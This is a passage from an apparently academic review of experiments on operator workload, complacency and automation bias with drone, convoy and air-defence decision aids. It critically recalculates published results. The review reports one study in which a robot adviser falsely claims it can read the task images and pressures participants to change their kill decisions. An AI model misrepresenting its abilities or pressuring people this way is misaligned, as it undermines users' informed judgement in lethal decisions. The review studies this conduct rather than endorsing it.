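Babaei and colleagues add that a heavy workload can lead to mistakes, but people who notice that they are failing may also feel that the work is harder. In their own tests with a text-entry task, they found little evidence that the NASA-TLX was sensitive to differences in difficulty or agreed with another workload questionnaire. This shows that the method can fail on a new task, but it does not invalidate the results from flight simulators, because typing is very different from air defence.

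NASA-TLX ratings are useful because they can show strain before operators start making mistakes, so a mismatch between ratings and performance is not necessarily a fault. If the two always matched, researchers could measure performance alone.

The performance scale creates a problem in experiments on automation bias because operators rate how well they think they did. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation and never finds out may rate the session a success. If that changes the performance rating from 40 to 10, the raw score falls by 5 points, and the work looks easier because of an undetected mistake. When the total falls, researchers should check whether it still falls without the performance scale.

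### Other measures of workload

Researchers often measure operators' spare capacity by adding a *secondary task*, such as answering radio calls during the engagement. Slower or missed replies suggest that the main task is using more of the operator's attention. However, the calls add work, and competing tasks can make operators miss automation failures. Some operators may also put the radio first and neglect the radar. The choice of task matters because people can often combine listening and looking more easily than two visual tasks. An operator might answer every call promptly and still have no time to read a second screen.

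Repeated ratings during the session can reveal short peaks. Suppose that an operator's workload is 20 for 58 minutes and 90 during a two-minute attack. The average over the hour is about 22, which seems low, but the operator might shoot down a friendly jet during the two minutes at 90. It is unclear whether a single rating at the end reflects the average, the peak or some mixture.

Boyce and colleagues used repeated ratings and the NASA-TLX to measure workload in the 45 students who monitored a robot vehicle. They expected displays with more information to increase workload, but found no significant difference on either measure. This is only weak evidence that the extra information did not increase workload, because an experiment with 15 people in each group can reliably detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation between two displays.

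Eye trackers can record signs of workload continuously, without asking operators to rate it. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and people may blink less when they are concentrating on a display. But pupils also react to light, and eye movements have many causes, so it is useful to include a change in difficulty that obviously affects workload. If an eye measure does not change between a busy period and a quiet one, there is little reason to trust it when comparing two displays. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, had 32 people work with a simulated robot during busy and quiet periods, and used both the NASA-TLX and eye tracking.

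### Six drones and one operator

Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, combined performance with several eye measures in a task close to weapons control. Thirty volunteers at a university in Seoul each supervised six simulated drones that flew themselves on reconnaissance and strike missions. When a drone entered a mission zone, the operator searched a photograph for a target and clicked a button to report it or, on a strike mission, to fire. If there was no target, the operator clicked a different button. Each session had 170 missions.

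The volunteers used a conventional console and an adaptive one. The adaptive console displayed the time left for each drone, turned parts of the screen red when five seconds or less remained, and recommended which drone to deal with first. An algorithm based that recommendation partly on where the operator was looking.

| Measure | Conventional console | Adaptive console | What Lim and colleagues expected |
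|---|---|---|---|
| Time per mission | 3.20 s | 2.93 s | Fall |
| Missions completed | 95.4% | 97.3% | Rise |
| Missions correct | 88.4% | 90.4% | Rise |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm | Fall |
| Time spent blinking | 7.6% | 6.8% (not significant) | Rise |
| Eye-movement speed | 1.44 m/s | 1.56 m/s | Fall |

Performance improved slightly, and the operators' pupils shrank by 3%, as they would if the work had become easier. But their eyes moved 9% faster, which Lim and colleagues had expected from a heavier workload. They suggest that the operators were quickly checking the new features, and that this helped them do better. If so, the faster eye movements were a sign of active supervision. This explanation is plausible but needs a separate test, because Lim and colleagues proposed it after seeing the result and found no significant difference in how much operators looked at the map, the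 control panels or other areas.

The smaller pupils are also hard to interpret. The adaptive console changed the colours on the screen, and a change in brightness could alter pupil size without any change in effort. The order of the sessions is also unclear, because the procedure lists the conventional console first, but according to the results section the order was random. If everyone used the adaptive console second, practice could explain some of the improvement.

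Lim and colleagues also report that "fan-out", an estimate of how many drones one person could handle, rose by 8%. They calculated it by dividing the time available for missions by the time operators needed. Operators needed about 8% less time per mission, so the rise in fan-out is largely the same finding.

The volunteers rated how helpful the new features were, but they did not complete the NASA-TLX or do a secondary task. The study therefore cannot show whether the work felt easier or whether the operators had attention to spare. Pupil size suggested a lower workload while eye speed suggested a higher one, which shows why researchers should be wary of using a single eye measure.

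### When automation lowers the score

If the NASA-TLX score falls after an aid is introduced, the aid may have taken over routine work and freed the operator to examine doubtful tracks, or the operator may have stopped checking the aid. Hart and Staveland recognised that people can reduce the workload they feel by dropping tasks or lowering their standards. A lower score alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a higher level of automation, because either change could have produced it.

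Most of the other workload measures have the same weakness. Suppose two operators each identify 40 aircraft without an aid and then another 40 with one, and the aid misidentifies eight. Their results without the aid are the same.

| Measure | Both operators, no aid | Operator who keeps checking | Operator who stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Average time to answer a radio call | 4.0 s | 2.8 s | 2.7 s |
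| Aircraft whose altitude the operator looked up | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Aid's errors caught | No aid | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Both operators report less workload and answer the radio faster. This secondary task correctly shows that they have attention to spare, but not whether they are using any of it to supervise the aid. Smaller pupils would be equally ambiguous, since either operator could be making less effort.

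The log of checks separates them. It is informative if the simulator hides the altitude until the operator asks for it, or if an eye tracker records whether the operator looks at it. The researcher also has to record checks in the session without the aid, because an operator who rarely checked the altitude before having the aid has not become complacent if they still rarely check it.

Less checking is not always harmful. A better display might let the operator spot an implausible identification without opening another window, and an operator might sensibly skip the checks on easy cases. Operators can also look at the altitude without taking it in, as the crew of the Vincennes demonstrated. The deciding measure is therefore how many planted errors operators catch. If they check less but catch as many of the aid's mistakes as before, the aid has probably saved them effort without weakening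 their supervision. If they catch fewer, at least some of the apparent saving in workload came from skipping work they still needed to do.

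## Testing whether over-trust makes operators miss failures

Operators who stop checking an aid tend to miss its errors, but they may stop for reasons other than trusting it too much. The usual explanation is that after an aid has worked well for a long time, the operator comes to trust it and looks at the raw data less often. When the aid eventually makes a mistake, the operator is looking elsewhere and does not notice, so never uses the veto. People often explain the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 this way.

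An experiment can show that operators with a good aid miss failures without showing that trust was the reason. Each link in the chain needs its own measure:

| Link | Measure | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Success raises trust | Trust ratings before and after a run of correct outputs | Growing familiarity with the console |
| Trust lowers checking | Logged checks or eye movements, compared with earlier trust ratings | Other tasks, or checks that take too long |
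| Less checking leads to missed failures | Whether operators who check less miss more planted failures | Differences in skill or tiredness |
| The operator does not veto because the failure went unnoticed | A separate way to report a suspected fault, alongside the record of vetoes | Operators who noticed but ran out of time |

To test whether over-trust makes operators miss failures, researchers have to ask about trust before the failure. An operator who catches a mistake by the aid will probably trust it less afterwards, while one who misses the mistake has no new reason to. Ratings from the end of a session will therefore tend to be higher among operators who missed failures, even if trust had no effect on what they noticed.

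Most of the evidence comes from simulated flying and process control (running an industrial plant from its gauges), not weapons control. Many of the participants were students, and missing a failure had little consequence for them.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the founding experiment, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants did three jobs at once on a simplified flight simulator: keeping a marker on a target with a joystick, managing fuel in a set of tanks, and watching engine gauges for faults. An automated system dealt with most of the gauge faults, and participants had to step in when it failed to.

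The system handled the same share of faults throughout for some people, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. People with the constant system detected 33% of its failures, and people with the changing one detected 82%. When people did all three jobs by hand, they caught more than 70% of the gauge faults, so people were much worse at noticing a fault with the constant system than with no system.

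This fits the idea that people trust a machine more and watch it less closely when its performance is steady, but we can't tell from the detection rates alone whether trust was involved. Half of the people with a constant system had one that handled only 9 of every 16 faults, a poor record. People with the changing system may also have stayed alert simply because its bad periods regularly prompted them to look at the gauges.

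In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected nearly all the failures, whether the system's reliability was constant or not. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and constant reliability made people miss them only when they also had other tasks.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the system fail only once in a session. About half of the people doing several tasks noticed the failure, so failures do not have to be frequent for people to miss them.

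### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events over about 67 minutes.

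Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent on six events that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while those without it missed 3%. (The NASA report also lists the aided students' success rate on these events as 65%, but its own averages give 59%.) Any response counted as noticing, even the wrong button, so the comparison measures attention more than skill. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, although reliable contrary evidence was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

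The aid still improved the overall score. Students who had it averaged 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly. They lost about two on the events it missed and, judging from the published averages, about four on those where it gave a wrong instruction. In a weapon system, these gains and losses would not carry equal weight, because identifying eleven more routine tracks correctly may not make up for shooting down one friendly aircraft.

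The students may not have over-trusted the aid. It announced 94% of events, but afterwards they estimated, on average, that it had announced only 81%. They still missed many of the events it failed to announce.

Differences between students fit the chain better. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka's text states that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the signs of the correlations contradict this. However, the students gave their estimates at the end, when those who had caught the wrong instructions would have known there were several and those who had followed them all might have thought there were none.

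Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. These correlations are less informative than they seem, because handing a job over to the aid is almost the same as not checking it.

Skitka tested another 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, and found that having a partner made no measurable difference to either kind of error. The partners had multiplication problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, so the experiment shows only that a busy colleague may be a weak safeguard. The finding is still relevant to air-defence crews, whose members all have their own work.

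Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one measurably reduced errors. Explaining the two types of error to them reduced commission errors from 3.8 out of 6 with ordinary training to 2.6, but it had no effect on omissions, where the system gives no instruction and so nothing prompts people to check.

### Attention, and the trouble with the word "complacency"

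Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain these errors mainly through attention. People with several tasks cannot watch everything, so they shift their attention from the task the machine seems to be handling to those that need constant action, such as steering. Trust, workload and a person's general attitude to machines influence how far they do this. As long as nothing goes wrong, people have no reason to look more often, so the habit grows stronger. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of this process. They conclude that experts are prone to it too and that simple practice does not prevent it.

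The nearly perfect detection in the gauges-only experiment supports this account. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) also supports it. In that study, an aid failed to warn air traffic controllers of two aircraft on conflicting paths. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

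Other results are harder to explain by a shift of attention. If the students with an aid in Skitka's experiment had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without one, but the difference was not significant. They also found the work just as difficult. The tracking score may have been too crude to show an improvement, or the students with an aid may have paid less attention overall.

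Automation bias can also occur without competing tasks. Lyell and Coiera's review, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), found it in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer in scans. Those tasks require difficult judgements, whereas anyone can see that a gauge is in the red. People may miss an obvious signal only when distracted, yet accept a wrong answer to a hard question even when they have nothing else to do. Identifying an aircraft from a few uncertain readings is probably closer to reading a scan than to watching a gauge.

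Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, argue that it renames what happened without explaining it. An investigator says that the operator missed the failure because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed failure. This is a fair criticism of many accident reports. An experiment can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring how often people check before the failure occurs, since that measure does not depend on whether they later catch it.

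Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why operators miss things when an alerting system is silent, because several different mechanisms can be responsible. Organisations then favour training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. The "Verify" prompt, for example, seems an obvious remedy if the operator is careless, but it made no measurable difference when Skitka tried it.

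### How well trust predicts misses

Even if the chain is correct, a trust questionnaire will probably be a poor way to predict who misses failures. Suppose that trust affects detection only by changing how much people look. The correlation between trust and detection is then roughly the product of the correlations for the two links. Patton's average for trust and looking was −0.31. If the correlation between looking and catching a failure were 0.5, the result would be

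−0.31 × 0.5 ≈ −0.16

This is about as weak as the average link between trust and use, so a small study that finds no link between trust scores and misses is poor evidence against the idea that over-trust makes operators miss failures.

How much operators look at the automated display is a better, though imperfect, predictor of missed failures. The controllers' eye movements are evidence that people who look less miss more, but not that trust made them look less. People can also miss a failure that is right in front of them. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, and people with a constantly reliable system still monitored them poorly.

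Infrequent checking can also be reasonable. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argue that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who checks as often as is sensible will miss some. In Skitka's task, a gauge stayed in the red for 10 seconds. An operator who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss about half of the faults, however carefully they read it.

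A researcher can't call that person complacent without knowing how often they should have looked. An event needed a response about every 40 seconds without the aid, but with it an event went unannounced only about every 11 minutes. Looking without a prompt was therefore about 17 times less likely to reveal something new. It was sensible for the students to look less often, but it is hard to say how much less often they should have looked.

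A simple rule gives part of the answer. A check is worth making if

*q* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the check reveals an error, *L* is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check. If one check in 1,000 reveals an error, the loss has to be more than 1,000 times the cost of a check. A student who misses a gauge loses almost nothing, so checking rarely may be quite rational. A Patriot crew that misses a wrong identification may kill a pilot, and the same rate of checking would be complacent.

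This makes it harder to apply the laboratory results to weapons. Crews who understand the stakes might check far more often than students do. But checking is also riskier during an attack, because time spent on one track leaves less for the next, and a real missile may get through. An experiment could test this by varying the penalty for a missed failure and recording whether people check more.

### Two convoy experiments

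Designers could try to help operators catch more errors by having the aid explain its recommendations. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. In each of two experiments, 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles while watching the vehicles' cameras for threats and answering messages.

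A software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from the map and from their commander's messages, some of which reported that a danger had cleared. The simulation paused until they decided, so they were under little time pressure at that point. Wright and colleagues counted each acceptance of a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency.

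One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last group saw the recommendation, the reason and how many hours ago the information had arrived. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the current route, and in the second it also showed them on the alternative route.

| What the agent displayed | First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | First experiment: correct decisions (of 18) | Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Second experiment: correct decisions (of 18) |
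|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 13.2 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 0.90 | 13.3 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 14.7 | 1.50 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, giving the reason cut the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted by about two-thirds. These people still turned down only about one of the 12 good suggestions, much like the other groups. Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think that it created ambiguity, and that people who were unsure what to make of a four-hour-old report deferred to the agent.

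Calling this complacency is questionable, though. Participants in the first experiment were told in the instructions that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so they had little cause to fear that accepting an unnecessary detour would do harm. Giving a reason for the detour may have helped by showing people which danger to look up in the commander's messages, rather than by making them less trusting.

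In the second experiment, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. People who saw only the recommendation accepted one wrong suggestion on average, which left little room for explanations to reduce errors. The explanations were also longer than in the first experiment and included how much weight the agent gave to each danger. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the explanations lost their effect because people had a better map, because the messages were harder to use, or because there were few errors left to prevent.

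The better map did not improve decisions overall. Among people who saw only the recommendation, those in the second experiment accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected 3.75 of the 12 good ones, compared with 0.85 in the first. Their total score was slightly lower. They had mostly become more reluctant to accept any advice, but a researcher who counted only wrong acceptances would conclude that the map had cured complacency. In air defence, a similar operator would shoot at fewer friendly aircraft but let more missiles through.

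The trust ratings also give little support to the idea that over-trust makes operators miss failures. In the first experiment, the group that made the fewest errors reported the least trust, averaging 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. But the group that reported the most trust, at 62, accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the group that averaged 59. Wright and colleagues collected these ratings after the last mission, so errors that people had noticed could have lowered their trust.

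Before the missions, participants also completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to be complacent about machines. In the first experiment, people with high and low scores rejected wrong suggestions at similar rates. In the second, people with higher scores made worse route decisions overall, and the scores explained about 14% of the variation. People with poorer working memory also accepted more wrong suggestions in that experiment. Some apparent misplaced trust may therefore be difficulty remembering which dangers the commander had cleared.

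### Not looking, or looking and following anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between *weak* and *strong* automation bias. In weak bias, the operator follows the aid's advice, or fails to act because the aid gave no alert, without looking at readily available contrary evidence. They consider this a form of negligence that closely resembles complacency. In strong bias, the operator has seen the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. They see this as a form of deference, in which the operator gives the aid's judgement more authority than it deserves.

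The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Putting the altitude next to the aid's recommendation could help an operator who never looks it up, but not one who reads the altitude, thinks the object is probably an aircraft and lets the missile launch because the computer disagrees.

Skitka had already tried to find out which of these explained commission errors. In an earlier flight-simulator study, as Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine, while 25% made the mistake with a traditional checklist. Skitka turned this situation into a written scenario for 70 students. The computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and the students knew how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions of the scenario, they showed no overall preference for the computer and usually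 followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not look at the other evidence, which would make these errors cases of weak bias.

The scenario is less decisive than that, because it told the students how reliable the computer was, which is what over-trusting people misjudge. Someone who believes that an 80% reliable computer is right 99% of the time will choose sensibly once an experimenter gives them the correct figure. Real operators have to judge reliability for themselves, so they could still be strongly biased.

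In two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, one source called for action and the other for doing nothing. People tended to follow the source that called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The wrong instructions in the flight task told students to press a button, so some of the commission errors there may reflect a preference for acting.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite, as an example of strong bias, a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. The 38 cases are about 7% of all the estimates, but that figure understates how often experts followed bad advice when they received it, because the total includes many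 estimates for which the AI gave no bad advice.

If those experts were unsure of their own estimates and the AI had served them well before, deferring to it could have been rational even though it sometimes turned out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that over-trust depends on what the aid can do, not on how confident the operator feels. In their example, a loan officer knows that an AI was trained on too few applicants with irregular incomes but still accepts its verdict on one. The example is convincing because the officer knew about the AI's weakness, whereas a bad result alone would not show that deferring was a mistake.

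Some arithmetic shows how much that knowledge matters. Suppose that an air-defence operator has read the altitude and is 60% sure that an object is a friendly jet, and that the aid then identifies it as a missile. If the aid is right 90% of the time about both jets and missiles, and its errors are independent of the operator's, the chance that the object is a jet falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

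The operator would be right to believe the aid over their own first impression. But if the aid recognises every missile and mistakes half of all jets for missiles, the chance is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 43%

An operator who knows about this weakness and still lets the missile launch is taking a very large risk with a friendly crew. To identify strong bias, an experimenter therefore needs to know how confident operators were before they saw the advice and what they knew about the aid's errors.

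A simulator could separate the two forms by hiding the altitude and speed of each object until the operator clicks to see them. After some of the decisions, the screen would go blank and the operator would report the altitude from memory. Each time an operator followed a wrong identification, the record would allow one of these interpretations:

| What the operator did | Interpretation |
|---|---|
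| Had time to open the data but did not | Weak bias |
| Opened the data but could not report it | Looked without taking it in |
| Reported the data correctly, judged the object to be a jet and still followed the aid | Strong bias, if the aid's known record did not justify deferring |

On a random half of the trials, the simulator could display the data automatically. If operators then stop following most of the aid's wrong identifications, the main problem was that they had not been looking at the data. The experimenter should also ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the aid's in some sessions but not others, because having to give one makes people look at evidence they might otherwise ignore.

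## Testing whether operators follow wrong targeting advice

A standard experiment on advice also asks participants for their own judgement first. They identify a target, see the aid's recommendation and then give a final answer. The researcher can compare the two answers to see whether the advice changed the participant's judgement, and whether the change was for the better.

### Four outcomes

Only cases where the participant and the aid disagree can show whether the participant follows the aid's advice. A participant who keeps an answer that the aid has just confirmed may have trusted the aid or ignored it. When the two disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, one of them must be wrong. The participant's first answer is either right or wrong, and the participant then either keeps it or switches to the aid's answer, so there are four possible outcomes.

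Suppose that an operator classifies 100 aircraft and gets 80 right at first. The aid is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the operator's. The two will disagree about 26 aircraft:

| | Operator switches | Operator keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aid wrong, operator right at first (8 aircraft) | Follows wrong advice: 2 | Rejects wrong advice: 6 |
| Aid right, operator wrong at first (18 aircraft) | Follows right advice: 15 | Rejects right advice: 3 |

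This operator gets 80 + 15 − 2 = 93 answers right, more than by working alone (80) or by copying the aid every time (90).

The aid gave wrong advice on 10 of the 100 aircraft. On two of those, the operator had already made the same mistake, so they could not switch to it. The operator followed the wrong advice on 2 of the other 8, or 25%. Dividing by all ten mistakes gives 20%, and dividing by all 100 aircraft gives 2%. All three rates describe the same behaviour, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator.

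Following wrong advice is a commission error if contrary evidence was available. Rejecting correct advice is algorithm aversion only if the aid is at least as good as the alternative. An operator who is right 95% of the time should ignore an aid that is right 60% of the time, even though this means rejecting some correct advice.

The method cannot produce omission errors, because the aid always gives advice. It may also make people look more independent of the aid than they would be at work, because on most consoles the computer's identification appears with the track, before the operator has formed a view they might want to defend.

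### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice. In the first of two experiments, 135 undergraduates each played the operator of an armed drone. On each of 12 trials, the student saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried.

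The students rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with the first answer on half the trials, whether or not that answer was right. Some students sat with a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw it projected on a screen, but the two groups' decisions did not measurably differ.

A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 adults.

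| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Fired or held fire contrary to their first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The 18-point fall in the first experiment applies only to the trials on which the robot disagreed. Almost no students changed an answer that the robot had confirmed, so its advice caused a fall of about 9 points over all 12 trials.

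The students still had some sense of when they were right. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% and they reversed 58.3% of their answers, so they must have abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. In the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues state that people were again less likely to abandon right answers, but the reported final accuracy of 41.3% implies the opposite. It would have been 44.8% if people had abandoned right and wrong answers equally often. The claim and the figure can both be correct only if first answers happened to be unusually accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed.

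The robot put some social pressure on people, such as thanking them for changing their minds and repeating its objection if they did not. This seems to have mattered little, because in the second experiment people switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they cannot show whether people would have resisted equally unreliable advice from a person.

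### Whether the switching was over-trust

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly inclined to over-trust unreliable AI. Whether switching was a mistake, though, depends on what a participant had reason to believe. Suppose that a person's first answer has a probability *a* of being right, the robot has a probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is the one who is right is

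*r*(1 − *a*) / (*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*))

This is more than one half whenever *r* is greater than *a*. A student with the average accuracy of 72% should therefore switch if they believe the robot is more than 72% accurate. If they think it is 90% accurate, they should expect to be right 78% of the time after switching. The true figure was 28%, because the robot's advice was random.

The students had some reason to think highly of the robot. It told them that it could process the kind of images in the task, which was untrue, and it agreed with them on the practice trial. It also said that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. They never learned whether any answer was right. In the second experiment, participants afterwards rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so most of their switching was consistent with their beliefs. (They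 may also have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.)

Holbrook and colleagues reply that people might have realized the robot was faulty, because it said it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But six disagreements in 12 trials is weak evidence of a fault. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a student who was 72% accurate about four times on average, and six or more times in about one session in six. Students who felt they were guessing could learn nothing about the robot from the disagreements, because even a perfect robot would contradict a guesser half the time.

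Participants trusted the robot more than its reliability justified, so "over-trust" is an accurate description. It is less fair as a criticism of them, because they had a false description of the robot and no way to check it. The equivalent problem in service would be a unit that fields software with an exaggerated account of its accuracy, and telling operators to be more sceptical would be a poor remedy.

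In the first experiment, students who switched their answers had been less confident in them than students who kept theirs, with average ratings of 49 and 66 out of 100. After switching, they were no more confident than before, so they apparently went along with the robot without being convinced. People in both experiments were also more willing to switch when they had identified enemies than when they had identified civilians, so the robot could talk them out of a strike more easily than into one.

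### Nine thousand people and some aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the aircraft-identification experiment that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later repeated at West Point. About 9,000 adults in nine countries learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or entirely hidden. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right in a randomly chosen half of the advised rounds.

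People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it disagreed with a person's first answer half of the time, regardless of their skill. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice agreed with, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The researchers treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it more directly measures ability.

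Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after about 20% of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate was 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Their main claim is that this pattern reflects aversion to the algorithm among novices, automation bias among people who know a little about AI, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

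The curve alone does not support that interpretation, because it counts good and bad changes together. If the people in the middle switched more often to right answers, their higher rate was an improvement. A smaller but more informative analysis in the appendix covers only the cases in which people switched to advice that contradicted them. Among people with low practice scores, the share of these switches that made the answer right rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. That suggests better judgement, although few people were at the top of the scale.

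### Recalculating the West Point results

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did score the four outcomes when they compared 236 cadets with 702 young members of the public. They used the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. They report that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. They also report "algorithm aversion" in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets', and conclude that military education reduces automation bias but not aversion.

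These percentages are hard to interpret because their denominators, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, appear to include every easy trial with an algorithm's advice. In about half of those trials the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Each person completed ten rounds, half of them easy, and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm. The expected number of easy trials with an algorithm's advice is therefore 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the public and 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 for the cadets, which is close to the published totals.

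| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Times people followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all easy trials with an algorithm | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of those with wrong advice (about half) | 18% | 8% |
| As a share of those with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | 35% | 10% |

The third row is well supported, because a regression Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran on only the trials with wrong advice gives almost the same rates, 18.2% and 8.3%. The last row is rougher, because it assumes that people's first answers were as accurate as during practice, 52% for the public and 77% for the cadets. If time pressure lowered the cadets' accuracy to 65%, their rate would be 12%.

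The recalculation strengthens the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often. The regression also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, and the gap remains. This is evidence against the idea that the cadets resisted bad advice only because they were better at recognising aircraft, but it does not rule that out, because five practice rounds measure skill very imprecisely.

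The aversion result is less reliable. The researchers define following advice as switching to it. A cadet who answered "friendly", heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer did not switch, so the trial seems to count as a rejection of correct advice. The totals support this reading. The cadets had 229 "aversion" trials out of roughly 258 with correct advice, or 89%, and the public had 718 out of about 796, or 90%. People whose first answers were mostly right are unlikely to have rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations.

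If the cadets' first answers were 77% accurate, about 199 of those 258 recommendations matched the answers they had already given. The cadets rejected about 30 of the other 59, or 51%. The same calculation for the public gives about 304 of 382, or 80%. The cadets may therefore have been considerably better than the public at accepting useful corrections, although the published conclusion was that the two groups were alike.

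These estimates are not good enough to replace the published ones. They imply that the public accepted 20% of useful corrections but 35% of harmful ones, which is strange for people who could barely tell the aircraft apart. The advice may not have divided evenly between right and wrong, or the coding may have another problem. The researchers could settle this by publishing the four counts for only the trials where the advice contradicted the first answer.

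A similar mistake may affect the reported rates at which cadets changed their answers, which were 8.5% after advice from the source described as well tested and 4.6% after advice from the one described as untested. Each source supplied half of the advice, so the overall rate should lie between those figures, but it was 14%. The two rates add up to roughly 14%, which suggests that the researchers divided the number of changed answers for each source by the total amount of advice from both. The real rates would then be about 17% and 9%. The ratio between them would be the same, so the cadets would still have responded about as strongly to how the source was described.

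Even with correct counts, "aversion" would be the wrong word for what the cadets did. The algorithm was right only half of the time, less often than the cadets, who were right about three-quarters of the time. They did not know this, but a cadet who ignored every recommendation would have scored better than one who accepted them all. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from cadets' confidence in their first answers.

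### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare*, the study that found algorithm aversion among 2,015 Israeli military personnel, appears to conflict most directly with Holbrook's results.

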